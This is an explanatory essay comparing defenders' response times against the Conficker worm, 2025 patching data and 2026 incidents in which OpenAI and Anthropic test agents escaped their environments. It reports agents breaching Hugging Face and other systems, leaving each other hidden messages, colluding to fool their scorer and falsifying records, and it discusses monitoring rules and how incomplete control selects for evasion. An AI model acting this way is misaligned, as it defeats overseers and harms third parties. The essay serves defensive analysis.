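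A self-copying AI might create resources by earning money to rent computers or by rewriting itself to run on cheaper ones. The millennia people needed to create new resources are a poor guide to how long an AI would take, because its copies could share useful discoveries almost immediately, in a fast form of cumulative culture.

However, companies that rent out computers can check who is paying and cut off a customer, so defenders partly control this resource. They would have less control over a system that learned to run on ordinary home computers, and would need to prepare for that separately.

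### Defenders can plan too

The extinct mammals are a poor guide to how well defenders would do against a self-copying AI. Giant sloths couldn't prepare for human weapons before people arrived, but computer owners and security teams can prepare for such an AI before it exists. They can repair known weaknesses, keep clean backups, and decide in advance who has the authority to disconnect an infected network.

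Preparation can shorten the response lag. If one copy becomes two each day, defenders who need 14 days to agree on a response and carry it out will face about 16,000 copies, while defenders who have already agreed and can act in four days will face 16. The AI's foresight could reduce that advantage, for instance if it waited until the defenders were short of staff.

Defenders don't always act on what they foresee. Officials kept releasing the rosy wolfsnail despite specialists' warnings. Computer owners also face a version of the hunters' problem, because securing a machine helps protect strangers as well as its owner, and any unsecured machine gives copies of an AI a place to run. Good preparation therefore depends on shared rules as well as accurate predictions.

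## The Conficker worm: how long defenders take to respond

Defenders can respond slowly even when they already have the right tools. The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another without anyone having to open a file or click a link, appeared in November 2008. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness the worm used, yet the number of infected computers kept rising for about two years. Conficker involved no AI, but defenders recorded its spread and decline unusually well.

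### From the patch to the peak

Most of the dates below come from the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. The last two rows come from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), which tracked infections in 62 countries until 2014.

| Date | Event | Time since the worm appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2008 | Microsoft releases a patch | 29 days before |
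| 21 November 2008 | Conficker appears | 0 |
| 29 December 2008 | A second version also spreads through USB sticks and weak passwords | 38 days |
| 11 January 2009 | Microsoft releases a tool that removes early versions | 51 days |
| 28 January 2009 | Defenders set up the mailing list that grows into the Conficker Working Group | 68 days |
| 12 February 2009 | The group announces itself | 83 days |
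| Around the end of 2010 | Infections peak in a typical country | About 25 months |
| 2014 | Nearly a million machines still carry the worm | About six years |

The first night was the fastest part of the spread. SRI International, an American research institute, was monitoring a block of internet addresses for suspicious traffic. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 computers an hour probed it for weaknesses, most of them infected with older malware. The number began to rise at six in the evening, and by nine the next morning it was 115,000 an hour. It doubled about every three hours overnight. Conficker must have grown even faster, because it accounted for few of the first 3,000.

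Nobody knows exactly how many machines Conficker infected. ITPro's *Timeline* (2009) reports a rise from 3.5 million to over nine million in January 2009. One security company estimated 15 million at the peak, which others thought too high. Researchers could count only internet addresses, and some providers give each customer a new address every day, so the records for 2009 contain 223 million addresses, far more than the number of infected computers. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted the addresses seen in each hour. This misses machines that are switched off but gives a fair picture of growth and decline.

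Removal didn't overtake new infections until the peak, so Conficker's response lag was about 25 months.

### Four clocks

The lag combines the time defenders take to detect the spread, produce a fix, install it on machines that are still healthy, and remove the program from infected machines.

Defenders took about a day to detect Conficker, which turned up on security companies' decoy computers almost immediately. CAIDA, a group that studies internet traffic, dates the first serious public evidence of an outbreak to 22 November.

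Microsoft released the patch 29 days before Conficker appeared, but it already knew of an attack on the weakness 11 days before the release. For the weakness exploited by the 2003 worm Blaster, the first known attack came 11 days after the patch.

Windows users installed the patch on 409 million systems in its first week, compared with 36 million for the Blaster patch. But in January 2009, more than two months after its release, an estimated 30% of Windows computers still didn't have it. Many owners rarely updated their machines, and people with pirated copies often turned off updates for fear that one would disable their software.

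Removal was the slowest of the four. A patch doesn't clean a machine that is already infected, and Conficker turned off automatic updates and blocked access to security companies' websites. Someone who cleaned a computer could reinfect it by plugging in an infected USB stick.

### The arithmetic of delay

While vulnerable machines are plentiful, the number of copies after T days is:

N = N₀ × 2^(T/d)

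Here N₀ is the number of copies at the start and d is the doubling time in days. If defenders take 28 days to respond, copies that double every 7 days multiply 16-fold, while copies that double every 2 days multiply 16,384-fold. Responding in 14 days cuts those factors to 4 and 128, so the two weeks matter far more when the spread is fast.

Faster copying also means defenders have to remove more copies each day to keep the number steady. With a 7-day doubling time, 100 copies become about 110 in a day, so defenders have to remove about 10. With a 2-day doubling time, 100 copies become about 141, so they have to remove about 41, or 29% of the total.

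Conficker's defenders fell far short of that. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including some it had infected before. If five million machines carried it and the total wasn't falling, people were cleaning at most 50,000 a day, or 1%. Cleaning 1% a day can stop a program from spreading further only if it would otherwise take at least about ten weeks to double.

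### Why the growth stopped

The doubling formula becomes inaccurate as vulnerable machines run out. At its first-night pace, Conficker would have doubled 224 times in 28 days, turning one copy into more copies than there are atoms in the Earth. By late December it had infected 1 to 1.5 million machines, a total that one copy would have reached within three days at that pace.

As Conficker scanned the internet for machines to infect, it increasingly found ones that it had already infected or couldn't enter. In its original form, it could infect only machines that were unpatched, online and not behind a firewall, which were far fewer than the 30% of computers without the patch. Asghari and colleagues think infections peaked when the worm had reached nearly every machine it could. Infections also tended to peak early in countries where they grew quickly, as one would expect if the worm was running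 out of machines to infect.

This limit is the carrying capacity, K, in the earlier equation for an invader and its enemies. If copies double every 2 days when machines are plentiful and defenders remove 1% a day, the number of copies settles at about 97% of K. After that, it can fall only about as fast as K, which shrinks as owners patch or replace their machines.

Patching before an outbreak lowers K and also slows the spread. Suppose copies try machines at random and would double every 2 days if no machines had the patch. If 65% of machines have it, each copy finds a vulnerable machine only 35% as often, and the doubling time rises to about 5.7 days. Over 28 days the copies then multiply about 30-fold instead of 16,384-fold. Patching most machines early can therefore help defenders a great deal, even if they never patch the rest.

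The height of the peak in each country is consistent with this. Asghari and colleagues allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Other things being equal, they found that peaks were about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in those with low rates, and 2.2 times as high in countries with less developed computing and communications. These are only correlations, but together the two factors accounted for 78% of the variation.

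### Cutting the worm off from its author

The defenders succeeded mainly in making the infected machines less dangerous. Those machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that an outsider can command. Every day the machines tried to contact 250 web addresses that the worm generated by a formula, and the worm's author needed to register only one of them to send new instructions.

Researchers worked out the formula, and the working group registered or blocked the addresses before the worm's operators could use them. It pointed many of them at its own servers, which let researchers count infected machines for years afterwards. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage domains such as .com and .cn took part. Many participants were volunteers who worked nights and weekends.

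That kind of defence works only while someone keeps it up. In late 2008 the security company FireEye and its partners used the same tactic against another botnet, Srizbi. They kept control of it for about two weeks, but FireEye lacked the money to continue, and the attackers regained control.

Conficker's author also adapted quickly. Four days after the working group's announcement, a version appeared that could receive updates without contacting a particular web address. The next version, which researchers identified within about three weeks of the announcement, chose from 50,000 addresses a day, spread over more than 100 national and other domains. It also let infected machines update each other directly. The Rendon Group reports that the author upgraded nearly a million computers, partly because the defenders missed two addresses in March. In April someone used the upgraded machines to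 sell fake antivirus software. As of the Rendon Group's study, the author had not acted again.

The worm could therefore do less harm even though millions of machines stayed infected, much as the Hudson River's mussels did less damage without becoming noticeably scarcer. But the tactic worked because the infected machines depended on instructions from outside. If a self-copying AI didn't need such instructions, as might be the case, blocking its communications would leave each copy as dangerous as before.

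### The slow clean-up

After the peak, infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, about 23% in the slowest countries and over 50% in the fastest. At the median rate, infections halve every 18 months and take about five years to fall by 90%. DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record* reports that nearly seven years after the worm appeared, more than 700,000 infected addresses were still trying to contact its controllers.

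No single event seems to have started the decline. Police arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus scheme in mid-2011, but infections were already falling by then, and the patch had been available for more than two years.

National clean-up programmes don't explain the decline either. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Infections fell no faster there than elsewhere. Because so few countries had these centres, the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The providers may also have ignored Conficker because the working group had already disarmed it.

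If so, they took a risk, because a machine that still carries an old worm is probably vulnerable to newer ones. About 15% of the internet addresses in GameoverZeus, a more serious botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. Address changes could have inflated that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still gives 6%.

Telling people about an infection doesn't guarantee they will remove it. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Finland, by contrast, has had a national system for notifying owners since 2005, and its infection rates have stayed low for years, though evidence from one country isn't enough to show that the system was the reason.

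In many countries Conficker declined even more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected. Much of the decline may reflect people replacing old computers. If so, Conficker was losing its habitat, as smooth cordgrass did in the Yangtze estuary. Tawny crazy ants, by contrast, collapsed suddenly when a disease reached them.

Defenders also faced easy conditions, because the attackers had abandoned the botnet years earlier. An active opponent could have kept finding new ways to infect computers.

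### Exploitation and detection in 2025

The most recent figures come mainly from companies that sell security services or work closely with those that do. These figures cover break-ins of all kinds, most of which don't involve worms.

Attackers now often start exploiting a weakness before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. It reports that exploitation began 7 days before the patch on average. A few very early attacks can produce such an average even if most attacks start after the patch. For example, if attackers first exploit nine weaknesses 5 days after the patch and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is also 7 days before the patch. The problem isn't new, since attackers also exploited Conficker's weakness before it was patched.

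The median intruder in Mandiant's 2025 cases went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 days in 2024. That is still far below the 2015 median, which was 146 days according to a press report on Fixed Intel. Organisations are also getting better at noticing intruders themselves, and were the first to do so in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024.

Some intruders stay hidden much longer. The median for espionage was 122 days, and a program called BRICKSTORM has lasted nearly 400 days in network equipment that ordinary security tools don't monitor. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so they can't find out how such an intruder got in. The medians also exclude intruders that nobody has found yet.

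Conficker was easy to detect because it probed computers all over the internet. A self-copying AI that spread slowly and imitated ordinary traffic might be harder to detect, as espionage is. If its copies doubled every 30 days and it went unnoticed for 122 days, each original copy would become about 17, which defenders could probably manage. If they doubled every 7 days, each would become about 176,000, although that many copies would be much harder to hide.

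Defenders also have less time to act on the first sign of a break-in. Criminals who break into a network often hand it over to a second group, which may then install ransomware. According to Kutscher, the median time between break-in and handover fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second group can start immediately.

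### How fast organisations install fixes

Organisations took longer to install fixes in 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of the weaknesses that are most urgent to fix because attackers have already used them. Verizon, a telecommunications company, studied how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with these weaknesses. The first three rows below come from CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The last two come from Abbasi (2026), *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, which describes data that the security company Qualys contributed to the study.

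| Measure, for weaknesses in CISA's catalogue | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch a weakness fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Median number an organisation had to patch | 11 | 16 |
| Share of individual cases still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Share of individual cases fixed before CISA listed the weakness | 16.6% | 12.1% |

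In Qualys's data, the organisations closed more cases than in any earlier year, and the median time from detection to repair held steady at 9 days. But the total number of cases grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more computers. Its case total rose by 78% in the last year, while the number of listed weaknesses at Verizon's median organisation rose by only 45%.

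The medians of 9 and 43 days probably differ because they measure different things. A company with 1,000 affected computers might repair half of them in 9 days, but it hasn't fully patched the weakness until it has repaired the last one.

It is hard to say whether patching has improved since Conficker. In 2009, 30% of Windows computers lacked the patch after more than two months. In 2025, 35% of Qualys's cases were open after four weeks, and about 9% seemed unlikely to close at all. The 2009 figure covers all Windows computers, including home machines, while the 2025 figures cover organisations that pay for a scanning service and should patch better than average.

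Abbasi suggests that patching may be nearly as fast as it can be while people have to review, schedule and approve each repair. He recommends automated repair, which Qualys promotes. His data are consistent with such a limit, but they could also reflect security teams with too few people for a rapidly growing workload.

According to Automox, a company that sells patching software, a CISA directive of June 2026 gives civilian federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous weaknesses. Agencies previously had about two weeks for anything in the catalogue. VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* reports that they have 180 days to meet the new deadlines. That period ends in early December, so it is too early to judge the results.

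If the agencies meet the three-day deadline, they could greatly limit how far copies spread. Copies that double every two days multiply less than threefold in three days but about three-million-fold in 43, assuming they don't run out of machines first. But the deadline can't help with a weakness that has no patch yet, and judging by Mandiant's figures, attackers seem to exploit many weaknesses before a patch exists.

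### What AI has changed

AI seems to be helping attackers move faster, but most of the available figures are too old to show by how much. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) claims that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit known weaknesses from months to hours. According to the same press release, the data predate the latest models. The study period ended in October 2025, before the 2026 incidents in which AI agents themselves reached outside systems.

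AI may have had little to do with the rise in break-ins through software weaknesses, from 20% to 31% of those with a known starting point. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers mainly blamed the rise on organisations being increasingly unable to keep up with patching, but expected new AI models to make the problem worse. Mandiant found malicious programs that query AI models while running, to help them avoid detection. But Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, and he attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures.

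AI has so far helped defenders most clearly by finding weaknesses, which speeds up only part of the response. Suppose it takes 30 days to find a weakness, 10 to write a patch and 43 to install it everywhere. If AI cuts the first step to one day, the total falls only from 83 days to 54. Finding more weaknesses may also slow the later steps, because the same people have more patches to write, test and install. Verizon advises security teams to prepare for an influx of patches as AI finds weaknesses faster.

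The people who receive reports of weaknesses are already struggling. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a backlog of reports that has forced some reporting programmes to close, including those of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, which paid people who found flaws in open-source software. Some reports turn out to be wrong, so a large backlog doesn't necessarily mean many dangerous flaws. But someone has to check each report, and AI can produce a plausible one much faster than a person can verify it.

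Patches can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out how to attack machines that still run the old one. If AI makes that comparison quicker, a faster supply of patches will protect organisations that install them promptly but could leave slower ones more exposed than before.

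## AI agents that reached outside systems in 2026: how soon they were noticed and stopped

Security companies noticed the Conficker worm within about a day but needed years to get rid of it. When AI agents got into other organisations' computers in 2026, noticing them took longer than stopping them. An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out long tasks by itself, for example by writing and running commands on a computer. Most of the known cases happened during tests by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The agents ran on computers their developers controlled, so they should have been much easier to stop than a worm.

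### When people found out

The dates for the attack on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for Anthropic's tests come from the account the company published on 30 July. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Delay | Disclosure |
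|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of three incidents in Anthropic's tests | April | Anthropic, 24 July | About 3 months | Affected organisations from 27 July, public 30 July |
| OpenAI agent opens files on the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | 6 to 11 weeks | Australian government, 10 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 2 days at most | Public, 16 July |
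| The same attack | 11–13 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face 20 July, public 21 July |

It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July.

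Both could be partly right, since the first warnings may have come on Saturday and the realisation on Monday. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that several security tools produced warnings during the attack, but nobody rated them as serious enough, so nobody connected them in time.

### Two weeks of warning

OpenAI had even earlier warnings. It was testing how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and it kept the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. In May, during training, some agents began using the server to leave each other messages, and on 26 May some used it to get onto the internet. An internal team saw an agent doing both around that time.

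On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff correctly traced the activity to the test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Better detection wouldn't have been enough in this case, because the tool had worked and people decided to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warning signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

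OpenAI acted on 5 July, after the agents overloaded and crashed the server. Staff found that the agents had taken control of it, so they rebuilt it, cancelled the agents' credentials, and blocked the weakness the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July the agents got onto the internet again through a different weakness, and later that day they set up a new message board.

OpenAI had trained some of these agents while the first message board existed, so they may have learned to look for message boards. Nobody has demonstrated this, but if they did, they adapted quickly. Conficker's author took four days to get around the defenders' first measures, and the agents took about one day after the tests restarted.

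### The attack on Hugging Face

The best outside account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and the records of their reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them found the new message board. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks, and they worked together on ways to fool the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring program worked.

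Within 13 hours of first running commands on one machine, the agents had administrator access to several groups of servers. They also took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The harm to customers seems to have been small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary by Hugging Face, according to which the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test.

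### What ended the attack

Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. The attack was already slowing by then. According to noze, investigators recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from 11 July and 3,892 from 12 July. METR found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but it doesn't know why.

This makes it hard to say how much the defenders achieved, for the same reason it was hard to credit wolfsnails with the decline of giant African snails. Hugging Face probably stopped the agents that were left, but its response might have taken longer, or failed, if all 700 had still been active.

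OpenAI played no part in stopping the attack because it didn't yet know about it. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems. While investigating, it found some Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them, and OpenAI realised that its own agents had carried out the attack. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI, according to a Reuters story relayed by Paganini (2026), in *Reuters*.

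Public disclosure by the victim, Hugging Face, therefore helped OpenAI identify its own agents. Without it, OpenAI would still have found the credentials, but it might have taken longer to work out what the agents had done with them.

### Switching the agents off

OpenAI could shut down the computers its agents ran on, which Conficker's defenders could never do. Even so, staff did not begin stopping the tests until 17:37 UTC on 19 July, about five and a half hours after the 12:03 alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took full control of one of the underlying servers.

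The rest of the shutdown took ten days. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had stopped all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it. Staff then discovered another, little-used version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had overlooked this version while it was running on computers the company fully controlled, and defenders would have a much harder job finding hidden copies on other people's computers.

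Stopping the agents also doesn't remove what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. Infected USB sticks could likewise bring Conficker back after a cleanup.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing records of its own security tests, a review it began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It stopped all such tests that day after seeing signs that Claude might have accessed the internet, and identified three incidents the next day. An outside company's test environment had been set up incorrectly and left connected to the internet.

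IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* describes all three incidents. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded during the hour it was available. An unreleased research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real.

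Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed the break-in, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. So at least two of the four organisations in the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases learned of it from the developer. Hugging Face may be better than most at detecting break-ins. Its monitoring uses AI to separate real threats from routine warnings, and the agents' attack was also very conspicuous, with about 17,600 recorded actions.

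In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complains that nothing in the company's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That complaint seems fair. The search took about a day, so the three-month delay was mostly because nobody had looked.

Spot checks would probably have missed the three incidents. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as finding that six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed had caused them. Reading a random 1% of the runs would have meant checking about 1,400 long records for a 6% chance of including any of the six. A company has to check every run, which in practice means using software to do most of the reading.

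The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported another incident on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Arctic Wolf's *What the OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Really Tells Us* (2026) reports that a person caught the unsanctioned code and refused it. This check came early enough to stop at least part of what the agent was trying to do.

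### What the defenders changed

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day, which matters because the agents did most of their work over a weekend.

The company's staff also tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and did in hours what would usually take days. The company is now telling other companies to prepare for such refusals.

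OpenAI is restricting its research systems' access to the internet and isolating risky agents more strictly. It is also expanding a system in which AI reads agents' reasoning and actions and looks for signs of trouble. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is meant to prevent a repeat of the 27 June mistake by requiring staff to have a good reason to let a suspicious test continue, rather than to stop it.

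If it works as planned, a pause would come about an hour after suspicious activity, compared with five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says the current system would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though an attack is easier to catch when you already know what it looked like.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it checked. The agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff, but similar falsifications could mislead a monitoring system that relies on those records.

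False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company runs 100,000 tests a day and its monitoring wrongly flags one in a thousand. Staff would get 100 false alarms a day, about four an hour, each with a 30-minute deadline. They would be tempted to make the system less sensitive or dismiss alerts quickly.

eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) lists similar changes at Anthropic, including real-time monitoring and stronger isolation. The company is also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security and planning an independent review by METR, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its checks before releasing the models had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It has added tests aimed at it, including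 one where the task has no permitted solution and the environment is deliberately set up wrong. It also expects monitoring to get harder as models improve.

Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. A pause gives defenders time to make repairs without having to deal with new agents, an option they don't have against a worm or an invading species.

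### Why these delays are a poor guide to a spreading AI

The agents were not a spreading population, and none of the accounts shows the AI models copying themselves onto other computers. The number of agents on the message board rose partly because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July, much as people stock a lake with crayfish. The agents also ran small programs, some of which restarted themselves, on Hugging Face's machines. These programs took instructions from agents running elsewhere, so cutting the network connection was enough to make them harmless.

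Schneier, a security expert, asks how the attack differs from the Morris worm, an experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988. He is asking about criminal liability, where the comparison is reasonable. But the two differ greatly in how quickly defenders can respond, because the Morris worm copied itself and nobody could switch it off from one place.

The developers had also turned off some of the usual safeguards for these tests. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that agents running with its ordinary instructions and software attack outside systems less than 1% as often as in its test setup. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened. These are the companies' own claims, and they provide little reassurance about a model whose operator has removed the safeguards.

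Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted by Tom's Hardware, considers the OpenAI case a failure of control, because a properly contained model couldn't have done these things. If he is right, part of the problem should be fixable. The incidents may be stronger evidence of carelessly secured test environments than of an AI's ability to escape a well-secured one.

Most of the dates also come from the companies involved, and some details have changed. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that both OpenAI and Hugging Face corrected their first accounts. METR worked independently and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR didn't check OpenAI's timeline.

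The table also leaves out every incident that nobody has discovered, which probably makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose agents caused 20 incidents this summer, and people noticed ten within a week but won't notice the other ten for a year. A table made in October would list ten incidents with an average delay of at most a week, while the true average would be about six months. The table is probably missing some cases. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies, though not all of them necessarily reached outside systems. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones, ideally with independent researchers.

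## Self-copying AI: whether its enemies would accumulate

None of the 2026 incidents involved an AI model spreading by itself across other people's machines, so nobody can yet observe how defenders would cope with a population of self-copying AI systems. Evolutionary biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether defenders would catch up.

### Domesticated and feral AI

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, claimed that competition between companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection, which will make them selfish and deceptive. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich responded in *The Selfish Machine* that natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits lead to more survival or reproduction. Dog breeding meets these conditions, yet it has mostly made dogs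 gentler.

On this view, the deciding factor is who controls reproduction. Boudry (2025), in an essay also called *The Selfish Machine*, calls animals domesticated if people decide which of them breed, and feral if they have escaped that control. By this standard, today's AI models are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release. But Boudry and Friederich accept that highly intelligent AI systems reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous.

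In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make almost the same distinction. They contrast "breeder" scenarios, where people choose which systems reproduce, with "ecosystem" scenarios, where whatever copies itself best becomes common. They warn that ecosystems reliably produce cheats and parasites, even when the copying programs are very simple.

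They doubt that AI will stay domesticated. Developers select AI models for intelligence, which could help a model escape, whereas breeding cows for milk doesn't make them better at escaping. Boudry replies that chess programs now far outplay any human but are no harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while an agent can run commands on a computer. The agents in the 2026 incidents got out of their test environments without any evolved drive to spread, so control can fail even if Boudry is right about where selfishness comes from.

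The two sides also disagree about open-weight models. Müller and colleagues think that when anyone can copy and change a model, the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry compares these models to medieval crops and dogs, which many people bred without a central plan. He seems right that having many breeders isn't the same as having none. But one careless or malicious breeder could release a self-copying system, and Boudry himself thinks this will plausibly happen at some point.

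### The precedent of computer viruses

If self-copying AI does spread, Boudry expects an arms race that neither side wins for good. Boudry argues in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that a new computer virus has an advantage at first, but defenders update their protection long before it reaches every computer. A discussion on Boudry's website describes viruses and worms as a decades-long natural experiment that has never come close to causing civilization to collapse.

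The malware record mostly shows human attackers competing with human defenders. Boudry's 2025 essay treats computer viruses as a marginal case of natural selection, because many don't mutate and an intelligent designer made them. Conficker changed when its author rewrote it and stopped changing when the author lost interest. A self-copying AI that could rewrite itself might keep changing indefinitely.

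It is also unclear how much defenders contributed to the decline of large worms. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, an essay on what self-copying AI would need, lists several causes. Defenders were responsible for some of them, such as better detection, faster patching and organised efforts to cut worms off from their controllers. But the internet also became less uniform, and attackers came to prefer stealth. Unknown weaknesses became so valuable for spying and crime that attackers stopped wasting them on easily noticed worms. Ecologists face the same problem when a bust has several possible causes, only some of which are enemies. If worms became rare partly because attackers chose other tools, we can infer little from their decline about an AI that keeps copying itself.

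Boudry's other precedent is that "parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction". This is a reasonable generalisation about parasites that depend on one host, but it is less reliable for enemies that have other hosts or prey, such as the chytrid fungus and Guam's brown tree snakes. A species can also avoid extinction and still suffer heavy losses, as Australia's rabbits did when myxomatosis killed more than 90% of them.

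The comparison is also a reason to expect a self-copying AI to spare computers, not people. The AI would live on computers, so it would have reason to keep them working. But it wouldn't necessarily depend on their owners, and it could harm people as a side effect without slowing its spread. Boudry recognises one exception to his rule, the large mammals that prehistoric people probably hunted to extinction. He thinks a feral AI would be different because it would face domesticated AI systems rather than giant sloths.

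### What incomplete control selects for

Müller and colleagues think that trying to control an evolving AI could make it harder to control. In a passage Boudry quotes, they argue that imperfect containment selects most strongly for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, concludes that human control over the reproduction of AI must be "absolute and complete". Boudry accepts the point about selection and agrees that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out, but he does not agree that this would mean the end of the world.

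An early bust could mislead defenders who track only the total number of copies. In a hypothetical case, there are 100,000 ordinary copies and ten copies of a variant that defenders have trouble finding. Both kinds double every ten days if nobody removes them, but each day defenders remove 10% of the ordinary copies and only 2% of the variant. The total falls by 96%, to about 4,000, over 15 weeks. Twelve weeks later it is back to 100,000, and nearly all of the copies are the variant.

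Australia's rabbits recovered in much the same way. But the example assumes that the variant already existed, and incomplete control can prevent one from arising by keeping numbers low. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* makes this point about epidemics. Measures that reduce transmission may favour some strains, but they also leave the disease with fewer cases in which to mutate. If one new copy in a million is hard to detect, a population that makes 1,000 new copies has a 0.1% chance of producing such a variant, while one that makes ten million is almost certain to. So control that begins early can be worthwhile even if it misses some copies.

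Farmers also try to slow resistance by containing a pest instead of eradicating it. According to *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, decades of experience have led them to believe that this keeps chemicals effective for longer. The surviving ordinary pests compete with the resistant ones and hold them back. Containment is a poor model for dealing with AI, because copies would compete strongly only once they had filled most of the available computers, so defenders would have to tolerate a huge population to get the benefit. The same paper finds that even in medicine, containment fails sooner than standard treatment in some situations.

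Defenders could instead combine methods that have little in common. If one copy in 1,000 can get past one method and one in 1,000 can get past another, only one in a million can get past both, provided the two abilities arise independently. Random mutations often arise independently, but an AI that understood both methods could work on getting past them together.

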